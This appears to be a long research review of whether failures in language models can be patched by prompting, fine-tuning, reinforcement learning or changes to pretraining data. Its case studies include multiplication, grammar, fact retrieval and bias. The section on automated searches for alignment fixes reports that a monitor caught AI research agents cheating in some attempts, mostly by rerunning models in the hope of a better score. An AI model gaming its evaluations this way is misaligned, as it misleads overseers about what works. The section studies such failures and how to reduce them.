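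Mistral-Small's flexibility also led it to change correct labels to wrong ones. With a definition taken from a dataset of hate speech on Twitter, it corrected 73.7 percent of its errors. Its highest rate of spoiling correct labels was 21 percent, and 78 percent of its labels had been right at the start. If both rates belong to the same definition and hold across the five datasets, it gained about 16 percentage points and lost about 16. Hegde's formula gives the same result, with a break-even point of $0.21/(0.737+0.21)$, or 22 percent wrong, which was Mistral-Small's initial error rate.

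Some of the remaining errors may instead reflect differences in judgment about what counts as toxic. The models' labels matched the datasets' slightly more often when the prompt contained a hate-speech definition from a different dataset (82.6 percent) than when it contained the dataset's own (82.0 percent). If annotators didn't apply their definition faithfully, a model that does will produce different labels. Casanova and colleagues also tested only models that had already been fine-tuned, so they couldn't tell which stage of training had produced the patterns of toxicity labeling that persisted despite new prompts. Their results are a good reason to doubt that better prompts would fix such labels, but they don't show what a few thousand labeled examples would do.

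### Four-digit multiplication

Training trials are harder to interpret because they involve many more choices. Multiplication shows how much those choices matter. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer without writing out steps.

Call the digits of the two factors $a_3a_2a_1a_0$ and $b_3b_2b_1b_0$, and those of the answer $c_7\ldots c_0$, with the units digit last. In long multiplication, each digit of the answer comes from a running sum,

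$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j+\left\lfloor\frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10}\right\rfloor,$$

which adds the products that belong in column $k$ to the carry from the column before. The digit $c_k$ is the last digit of $\hat c_k$, and the rest carries over. For $47\times86$, the first running sum is $7\times6=42$, so the answer ends in 2 and 4 carries over. The next is $7\times8+4\times6+4=84$, which gives a 4 and carries 8. The third is $4\times8+8=40$, and the answer is 4042.

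With standard training, a model with two layers got under 1 percent of answers right, and 60 passes through its 80,800 practice problems worked no better than 13. A model with 12 layers did just as badly. Both got about 80 percent of the individual digits right, because they learned the outer digits but not the middle ones. The units digit $c_0$ needs one product of two digits and $c_1$ needs three, while the leading digit $c_7$ depends mostly on the leading digits of the factors. The models learned these three almost immediately and $c_2$ somewhat later. They never learned $c_3$ to $c_6$, which need between 10 and 16 products each.

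By that point all the remaining error came from the middle digits, and it stopped falling even though training had nothing else to correct. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, a setting of the parameters that no small adjustment improves. This is plausible because the answer shows only the last digit of each running sum. A model that has combined nine of the ten products for $c_3$ will still usually get $c_3$ wrong, so training rewards little of the partial progress. The researchers also tried to read the running sums off the models' activations with a linear formula, which worked far better in a model that could multiply than in one that couldn't.

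Two changes to the training fixed the failure without adding a layer. In one, each practice problem at first included the full written calculation. The researchers then removed a little more of it on each pass through the data, until only the question and answer were left. The other kept the original problems and added a term to the training objective that penalized the model when the running sums could not be read off its attention layers.

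Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, achieved most of the repair by putting a space between digits. They trained a six-layer model on a million problems, with no written steps. The space gives the model an extra position just before each digit of the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal state at that position with one from a problem with a different carry, the digit often changed to match, which suggests that the model uses the position to hold the carry. They have not yet separated this explanation from others, such as the extra computation that more positions allow.

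| Trial | Layers | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, standard training | 2 | under 1% |
| Same, larger model | 12 | under 1% |
| Same, written steps gradually removed | 2 | 100% |
| Same, added loss on the running sum | 2 | 99% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, digits without spaces (one run) | 6 | 1% |
| Same, digits with spaces (best of three runs) | 6 | 89% |

The successful runs show that a two-layer transformer has parameter settings that work for the task and that training can find them. An evaluator who had seen only the standard runs could reasonably have argued that transformers of this size cannot learn the task, because six times the layers and more than four times the training made no difference.

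These trials don't show that a patch would rescue a finished model. Bai and colleagues call their standard training "fine-tuning", but they started every model from random parameters, and their successful runs changed either the data or the objective. They note that the inventors of the method with disappearing steps had applied it to a pretrained model, where it would count as a patch. They also cite an attempt to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter model, which levelled off at 95 percent.

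Whether multiplication counts as fixed also depends on how long the numbers can get. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency*, argues that such training methods work only at a fixed length and don't address the real cause, a mismatch between the task and how a transformer receives and processes it. Wei arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a network of 321 parameters that repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbors. After training on numbers of up to 6 binary digits, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 digits without an error in the tests. A small transformer given the same grid learned the single steps perfectly but failed when repeating them on longer numbers.

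The comparison makes the small network look slightly better than it is, because the grid already contains every product and the training data included each correct intermediate step. But a buyer who needs products of any length would be right to take Wei's objection seriously, since 99 percent accuracy on four-digit numbers would not repair the failure for them.

In practice, the buyer would ask for a calculator. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) describes a test in which models added two numbers of up to 100 digits and wrote only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. Adding such a tool is a patch, and it works whether or not the model could ever have learned to add long numbers without it.

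Models without tools still make these mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, none larger than three digits by four. The models got between 25 and 61 percent right. With spaces between the digits, Llama-3.2-3B still got only 25 percent right. Satariyan and colleagues had trained their model on spaced digits from the start, so spacing can work when it is part of training but fail when it is only added to the prompt.

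### Automated searches for alignment fixes

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try many training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They studied each failure in an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing ways to train the failure out. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor and could not involve training the model to copy a stronger one.

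The agents had to improve three to five tests of the failure at once. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved,

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}},$$

and combined the results in a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that fixed two tests and left the third untouched therefore earned nothing. This breadth turned out to matter, because agents that worked on only one test found methods that did not generalize.

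For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all comparisons they reduced the failures in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor. Fine-tuning can evidently reduce these ten failures at modest cost, but it did not eliminate them. In two of the sycophancy runs, for example, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

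The selection of cases favored success, so ten successes out of ten are limited evidence that most alignment failures are patchable. Chen and colleagues excluded any pairing of model and failure in which the model started below 5 percent on a test, because such a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability to do better. That makes sense for comparing training methods, but it removes the cases most likely to need more than fine-tuning.

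The repairs also made all ten models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The models still passed the check for lost abilities, because it had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

In a trial closer to commercial practice, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the agent had found a set of about 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score to 65 percent on an audit of all ten failures. The released version, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such improvements survive extensive further RL on other tasks.

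### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

One successful trial shows that a failure can be patched in the model tested, provided the fix also works on new cases. Memorized answers don't count, such as those of the search model that Weller and colleagues trained on its own test queries. Even a fix that passes held-out tests may fail against attacks the tests didn't include.

To show that a failure can't be patched, researchers would have to rule out every patch of a given kind within a given budget. An unsuccessful trial rules out only the recipe it used, including the starting model and the data. For example, RL can fail on a base model but succeed after that model receives continued pretraining.

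Unsuccessful trials still count for something, depending on how likely they were to find a fix. Let $p$ be the probability, before any trial, that a fix exists, and let $q$ be the chance that a trial would find it if it did. After $n$ independent failures, the probability that a fix exists is

$$\frac{p(1-q)^n}{p(1-q)^n+1-p}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 50 percent. Three failed trials that each had a 60 percent chance of finding the fix reduce $p$ to 6 percent. If each trial had only a 10 percent chance, $p$ falls to 42 percent.

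Independent trials are hard to get. When Bai and colleagues added layers or training time, they repeated a recipe that had already failed, so the extra runs added little evidence against other recipes. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also tended to converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If that search had failed, its hundred or more attempts might have provided only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

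### The record to ask for

A developer who reports that a repair worked, or that no repair can work, should be able to produce a record of every method tried, including those that failed, with the training data, computing budget and number of runs for each. Without the full record, an evaluator can't tell a reliable method from one that scored best by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their winning scores are biased upward because they took the best of roughly 150 methods for each failure.

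They also had each agent describe its method in writing before seeing any result, which prevents it from making up a convenient explanation afterwards. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a better score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the concern that automated research may contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor the humans checking them notice. This is a reason to have someone outside the company repeat the winning method.

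The record should show where the held-out cases came from and whether anyone used them to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used their held-out cases to choose which method to pursue, so they treat the conversations with the auditor, which played no part in that choice, as the real test.

To judge side effects, the evaluator needs the repair rate and the damage rate separately, because a small net gain can hide many new errors. The developer should also state how large a loss the tests could have missed, since "no significant loss of ability" means little if the tests could not have detected a ten-point drop.

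A claim that a failure cannot be patched needs evidence that the trials had a reasonable chance of finding a patch if one existed. One way to check is to run the same procedure on a similar failure that is known to be fixable. If the procedure doesn't fix that failure either, its lack of success on the disputed one is only weak evidence that no patch exists.

Another approach is to check whether the training data covered the missing skill at all. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*, by Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a tool called GoalCover that helps the developer split a goal into smaller skills, then uses a language model to score every training example against each skill. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the data for certain skills, the scores for those skills fell by 25.6 percent on average, and the scores for the others fell by 2.1 percent.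 On a task that involved summarizing financial documents, filtering the data with the tool raised the trained model's average grade from 3.77 to 4.12 out of 5, and adding artificial examples aimed at the goal raised it to 4.20.

The record should also break results down more finely than pass or fail. In the multiplication trials, accuracy was only 1 percent, but the digit-by-digit results showed that all the remaining error was in four middle digits. Bai and colleagues could then work out what those digits required and add it to the training objective.

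## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Adding layers or training time did not help the small transformers learn multiplication, but changing the problems they trained on did. Researchers can test the role of data more directly by training two models with the same architecture, objective and amount of text, changing only the content of the text. If the model with the changed text succeeds where the other fails, the architecture can do the task and the original data lacked something. That alone doesn't show that the failure is built in, since fine-tuning might supply the missing material just as well.

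### Grammar tests that models fail

*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) applied this design to English grammar. It used BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests made of sentence pairs that differ in one respect. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. One test concerns the words "only" and "ever". "Only the teachers whom Maria admires have ever complained" is grammatical, but "The teachers whom only Maria admires have ever complained" is not.

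Researchers trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 design with 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) of web text. The model scored below chance on nine tests. For each of these tests, they trained a new model from scratch after replacing 1 percent of the text with documents written by a larger language model. The documents imitated many genres, and each had to contain a sentence of the kind the test uses, which came to about 3,000 relevant sentences per test. To check whether machine-written text in general could explain the gains, they also trained a control model on the same amount of machine-written text that did not target any of the tests.

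| Accuracy (%) on tests of | Web text only | 1% random synthetic text | 1% targeted text | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" with "ever" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| "It's himself that Robert admires" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 | 49.6 |
| "There is" with "each" or "every" | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 | 57.6 |
| Questions about part of a clause used as subject | 40.4 | 31.3 | 52.2 | 49.9 |
| "The girls who met David blamed themselves" | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 | not given |

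Eight of the nine scores rose with targeted text, while the control's scores mostly stayed level or fell. But not all eight tests are fixed. Two stayed below 50 percent, at 41.2 and 44.2, and two reached only about 52 percent. The other four reached between 62 and 79 percent.

The largest gain, from 20.9 to 69.4 percent on the "only" test, is also partly in doubt. Two models whose added text targeted unrelated constructions scored 44 and 45 percent, so about half of the gain may have nothing to do with the 3,000 sentences. Renduchintala and Bhatia report one score per condition, which makes it hard to separate side effects from chance. Their result for "It's himself that Robert admires" is better supported. Text aimed at other tests left that score between 28 and 51 percent, while as few as 30 relevant sentences raised it to 72.3.

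Even there, the model may have learned something narrower than the rule. The added sentences followed the same template as the correct test sentences. The wrong version is "It's himself that admires Robert", so a model could choose correctly by learning that a noun usually follows "It's himself that". An evaluator would want the rule tested on sentences with a different structure.

The usual remedy is more data and a larger model. Meta's Llama-3 70B has over 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, yet it did no better than chance on the "himself" test. More ordinary text evidently doesn't guarantee that a model learns a rare construction, though it can help. With 100 times as much web text and no targeted sentences, GPT-2 Small improved from 20.9 to 57.8 percent on the "only" test but made no progress on "himself".

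The one test that targeted text did not improve requires the model to link "themselves" to "the girls" and ignore David, who is closer. The drop from 49.0 to 46.0 percent means little, since the score moved between 45 and 52 percent when the added text targeted other tests. Smaller amounts of targeted text did not help either. These results don't show that the architecture can't learn this rule, because Renduchintala and Bhatia tried only one architecture at one size and never used more than 1 percent targeted text. They suspect that the distracting noun makes the rule hard to learn and that the model may need many more examples.

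### Facts a model can recite but not use

Renduchintala and Bhatia didn't check whether fine-tuning a finished model on the same sentences would have worked as well. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already run a similar experiment on facts. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested them on questions about the other half.

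When each person had one biography, with the six facts always in the same order, the models could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the new questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. Accuracy after the same fine-tuning was 96.6 percent when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. With only one biography per person, accuracy stayed low even when the researchers used a larger model, made up to 1,350 passes through the biographies, or tried many fine-tuning settings.

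To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one wording, the classifier was right about 2 percent of the time until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. The model had learned to predict the employer from the combination of birthday, hometown, university and major that came before it, rather than from the person's name, which is all a question supplies. With varied biographies, classifiers could read all six facts as soon as the name had appeared.

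Varying the wording and varying the sentence order each improved accuracy. Five wordings of each biography with the sentences in a fixed order gave 41 percent accuracy, and one wording with the sentences shuffled five ways gave 70 percent. Giving varied biographies to only some of the people also improved accuracy on questions about the others. Accuracy rose similarly when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the pretraining data. The model then correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half, although each person still had only one biography.

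For the models and fine-tuning methods in this experiment, the failure was built in, since only changing the pretraining data removed it. Fine-tuning did teach the models the answers it included, so a developer could patch any fact that users complain about, but the models would still fail on facts that hadn't been patched. As with the hallucination bounds, the risk is greatest for facts that appear only once in the training data.

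More recent experiments suggest that a repair doesn't always require changing the pretraining data. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained model in two stages. In the first stage, one copy was trained on facts about capitals written only as statements, and the other on the same facts written as statements, questions and three other forms. Both then received identical training on new, invented capitals, in statements such as "The capital of X is Y". Both could complete those statements for over 99 percent of the new facts. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", a form new to both copies, the first never gave the right capital, while the second did so 97.7 percent of the time.

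Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts left its accuracy at zero. It had still learned the facts, since it answered 96.3 percent correctly once the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that the statement form produces. The second copy had learned a way of answering that didn't depend on particular facts. First-stage practice with currencies worked nearly as well as practice with capitals, and even practice with wrong capitals raised accuracy on the list form to 63.9 percent. This repair needs no new pretraining, but in these experiments the practice came before training on the facts. A developer who tried only longer training on the facts would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning can't solve the problem.

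Questions that require a model to combine two facts are harder. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on facts from biomedical and academic databases. For example, a model might learn that a gene is active in embryos and that a drug targets that gene, then be asked which drug targets the gene active in embryos. The models memorized at least 97 percent of the single facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of the two-step questions.

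Dai and colleagues attribute this to routing, meaning that the model stores the new fact in layers where the computation that combines facts doesn't use it. They tested this by copying the model's internal representation of the starting item from one layer into another while the model worked on a question. In a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the biomedical questions from 11.4 to 54.2 percent, compared with 18.4 percent when they copied a representation from an unrelated fact.

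The 54.2 percent is an upper bound, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the most effective layers. Nearly half of the questions also remained unsolved, so the result doesn't show that routing explains the whole failure. For a 7-billion-parameter model, asking it to reason step by step achieved much of the same improvement, 39.0 percent against 50.4. But Dai and colleagues also used the diagnosis to develop a patch, adding a term to the fine-tuning objective that pulls the representation in a middle layer toward the one in a later layer. This nearly doubled two-step accuracy in two Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two Llama models, without any two-step questions in the training data. Since the starting accuracy was low, most answers were probably still wrong.

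### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers now rely on reinforcement learning more than any other patch for mathematics and programming. If it can only make a model more consistent at what it already does occasionally, then solving problems that the base model never solves would require different pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning is limited in this way.

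Much of the argument uses a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A problem that it solves with probability $p$ per attempt contributes

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A base model that has a 2 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt would score 2 percent with one attempt per problem and 92 percent with 128. An RL-trained model that always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest would score 60 percent in both cases. The RL-trained model is a much better product, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

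Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. The researchers read a base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one fully sound solution for 24 of them. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

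Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion about 20 released models whose starting versions already wrote out long chains of reasoning. These tests limit the length of an answer, and a model scores zero on a problem if it reaches the limit before finishing. Yang therefore divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. After subtracting the reverse cases, the third part was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four test sets. Under tight limits, 82 percent of the change came from finishing, and the starting models recovered most of that when the limit was raised.

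Smaller findings support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after RL, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), setting the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to that of its RL-trained version. Changing the associations in the training data can remove this effect.

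The case that RL creates new abilities rests mainly on artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the pretraining data contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a model on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After RL, it solved some of these problems within 16 attempts by merging several steps into one, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". A pretrained model with 4 billion parameters learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits, and it used one that training had never demonstrated or required.

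These results conflict less with Yang's than they seem to. The hard levels in Abdulsalam and colleagues' task use the same rules as the easy ones, but a step-by-step solution no longer fits within the length limit. By Yang's accounting, at least part of the gain would count as finishing. Whether a shortcut is a new ability or a quicker use of an old one depends partly on how ability is defined, but either way it helps a user who needs an answer within the limit.

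Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the best explanation of why the studies disagree. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems in that range, RL raised the share solved on the first attempt but not the share solved at least once in 128 attempts. On longer problems it raised both, if the RL problems were slightly harder than those in pretraining. Training on much harder problems did not work, presumably because the model almost never succeeded, so RL had little to reinforce.

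Another experiment kept the RL recipe fixed and varied the pretraining data. In pretraining, the models learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but saw only the simplest two-operation problems in another, such as teachers in a school. RL then used both settings equally. If the second setting made up none or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1 percent RL succeeded, even on problems of 20 operations. In the string-rewriting experiments, models discovered shortcuts during RL only if the pretraining text contained runs of successive reductions. The same number of reductions scattered through the text did not have that effect.

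RL can evidently combine skills into behavior the base model almost never produces, but the model must first learn those skills in pretraining. So when RL fails to fix a problem, the architecture may still be adequate. A developer can start with a test that takes little compute, which is to sample the base model many times. If some attempts succeed, RL can reinforce them. If none do, the developer should check whether the base model has the simpler skills the task requires before concluding that the design is at fault.

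### Finding the missing text

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, tried to identify what a base model lacked from its failures after RL. They collected the model's attempts at training problems and searched for short phrases that rarely appeared in successful ones. For OLMo2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, only 5.6 percent of attempts at school mathematics that contained "Let's recheck" succeeded. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the phrases referred to particular operations, such as "the inverse of A", and none of the 56 attempts containing that phrase succeeded. The phrases mark where attempts go wrong but don't necessarily cause the errors.

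The usual RL method teaches a model little at these places. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem, gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive score $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If one of five attempts succeeds, it scores 2 and the others score −0.5. If all five fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Every word in an attempt gets the same score, so a failed attempt that contains "Let's recheck" becomes less likely as a whole, but the score doesn't show what should have followed the phrase. The model can learn that only from attempts that recover, and about 33 of the 591 attempts with this phrase did. Over the whole of RL, OLMo2-1B's accuracy on its training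 problems rose from 0.2 to 47 percent, while the share of attempts that contained the failure phrases stayed between 5 and 7 percent.

Wang and Chen then searched OLMo2's published training data for documents containing the phrases and extracted the surrounding text. They continued pretraining the base model on 35 million tokens of this text, then repeated the same RL. For control models, they used an equal amount of text found with neutral phrases such as "step 1". The targeted text led to higher accuracy than the control text in 10 of 11 settings, although one of those 10 required 100 million tokens.

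| Accuracy after RL (%) | No added text | Neutral text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B, school mathematics, text added early (three runs) | 37.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2-1B, school mathematics, text added to the released base model (three runs) | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, school mathematics (one run) | 74.5 | 73.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed questions (one run) | 72.9 | 72.1 | 74.0 |

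"Early" here means before mid-training, a shorter phase on selected text that OLMo2's developers put between the main pretraining and RL. Among the OLMo2 runs on school mathematics, adding the text early produced the largest gain over the control, 2 points. But much of that gain came from the control's neutral text lowering scores. Compared with adding no text, the gain was 0.8 points, and repeated runs under identical conditions typically differed by about a point. Most of the other comparisons rest on a single run.

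If each comparison were a coin flip, ten or more wins out of 11 would still occur only about 0.6 percent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because several settings share the same targeted and neutral texts, so their results aren't independent. In two settings, the targeted text also did little or no better than adding nothing. OLMo2-1B fell from 52.6 to 51.5 percent on mixed questions, and Qwen3-1.7B rose from 62.4 to 62.5 percent.

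It is also unclear whether the text repaired the failures diagnosed from the phrases. Qwen3-4B's success rate on attempts that mentioned "the inverse of A" rose from zero to 49.9 percent, which suggests that the model had learned a missing skill. OLMo2-1B produced "Let's recheck" nearly four times as often as before, but its success rate after doing so rose only from 5.6 to 6.3 percent. Wang and Chen acknowledge that they can't attribute the gain in accuracy to targeting the failures they had diagnosed. A curated collection of mathematical text worked equally well on school mathematics when they added it to the released model.

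Before any RL, training on 35 million targeted tokens raised Qwen3-4B's average on eight mathematics and science tests from 37.5 to 40.5 percent, but training on a billion tokens lowered it to 18.8 percent.

### Access, cost and scale

All these experiments require control over training, and most also require the training data. Wang and Chen could search OLMo2's data because its developers publish it. Qwen3's developers don't publish theirs, so Wang and Chen used OLMo2's data as a substitute for those models. An outside evaluator of a commercial model usually has neither the data nor the means to retrain it. Methods that trace a behavior to particular training documents are meant to avoid retraining, but they also need the data.

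The other obstacle is the computation training requires, which grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. In the grammar experiment, GPT-2 Small went through its 100 million tokens 20 times, so a single run at the scale of Llama-3 70B would take about four million times as much computation. A proper comparison needs at least two runs, and more to measure how much the results vary by chance. Researchers therefore mostly use small models, although developers sometimes run the experiment in reverse on larger ones by filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

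Results from small models can mislead developers about larger ones. GPT-2 Small's improvement with more web text suggests that a large model may learn from ordinary text what a small one learns only from targeted examples. A repair may also matter less as models improve. In Wang and Chen's experiments on released base models, the repair's advantage over neutral text on school mathematics shrank from 2.4 points for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.6 for Qwen3-4B, which already answered over 90 percent of the questions correctly. A developer who uses a small experiment to explain a failure in a large product should therefore repeat it at several model sizes and show how the effect changes.

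## Bias experiments that swap base models and fine-tuning data

Researchers who can't afford to pretrain a model twice can download base models for free. They can then fine-tune each of two models separately on the same two datasets to see whether a failure depends on the base model or the fine-tuning data. Most such experiments study bias, which developers often try to remove by fine-tuning.

### Cross-tuning

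*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists have described in people. For example, a model shows the framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent mortality rate. The researchers used two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose usual fine-tuning datasets are also public (Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5). They fine-tuned each base model on both datasets, a design they call cross-tuning, with three random seeds per combination. They then scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases.

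Each test has a control version and a treatment version. In one, the control asks what share of a factory's testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The treatment first asks whether the share should be above 74 percent, a number that tends to pull people's answers upward. If the model answers $c$ in the control and $t$ in the treatment, its score on most of the biases is

$$\pm\frac{t-c}{\max(t,c)},$$

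with the sign chosen so that a positive score means a humanlike bias. A model that answers 40 percent in the control and 50 percent in the treatment scores 0.2.

The 32 average scores place each model at a point in a 32-dimensional space. Itzhak and colleagues then checked whether models with the same base lay closer together than models with the same fine-tuning data. One of their measures, the silhouette score, compares a model's average distance $a$ to its own group with its average distance $b$ to the other group:

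$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

An average near 1 means two tight, well-separated groups, and an average near 0 means the grouping explains little. Grouping by base model gave an average of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. Models were about 11 percent closer to those with the same base model than to those with the other one, and about 4 percent closer to those with the same fine-tuning data than to those with different data. The base model clearly mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but most of the variation between models had other causes.

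Individual biases behaved differently:

| Mean score over three runs | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Negativity bias (giving bad news too much weight) | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

Belief bias and the framing effect followed the base model. Negativity bias seems to have followed the fine-tuning data, but chance could explain that, since the three runs of OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10. An evaluator who fine-tuned each combination only once could easily have attributed a bias to the wrong source.

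The framing result also depends on how much fine-tuning the models received. To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The developers' fully fine-tuned versions of OLMo and T5 score 0.35 and 0.44, so the large gap in the table disappears. The lighter training reproduced at least 85 percent of the gain on a test of general knowledge, but across all the biases its average scores correlated only moderately with those of the full versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

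A second comparison avoids this problem. Itzhak and colleagues scored six fully fine-tuned models that other groups had built from Llama-2 or Mistral, using either the Tulu-2 or the ShareGPT dataset. Grouping the models by base model again gave a higher silhouette score (0.096) than grouping them by fine-tuning data (0.014). But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in ten.

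### From origin to repair

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases mainly originate in pretraining. Their experiment supports the broader claim that many of them originate before fine-tuning. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training objective as well as pretraining data, and swapping base models can't separate the effects of these differences. Llama-2 and Mistral are much more alike in design, which makes architecture a less likely explanation but still doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data.

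Knowing the bias's origin for certain would still not settle whether a patch could work. Tulu-2 and Flan were written to teach models to follow instructions, not to reduce the framing effect. A developer targeting that effect might fine-tune on pairs of differently framed questions with the same correct answer. The swap compared only Tulu-2 and Flan, so it provides little evidence about whether such a patch would work. Fine-tuning aimed at a particular failure can have much larger effects, as the automated searches for alignment fixes showed.

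The relative influence of the base model and the fine-tuning data also depends on which models and datasets the researchers choose. If they had compared two similar base models and two very different datasets, the data could have had more influence than the base model.

### Whether social bias survives fine-tuning

Research on social bias, such as stereotypes about gender or race, had already produced conflicting answers. The bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes learned in pretraining cause discrimination after fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* with RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments.

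Reducing bias in the base model did little to reduce bias after fine-tuning. In one case, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". The share of women in each occupation's fine-tuning examples predicted such gaps much better than the base model's bias did. Balancing the numbers of men and women in those examples didn't close the gap either, possibly because the sentences around the pronouns still differed.

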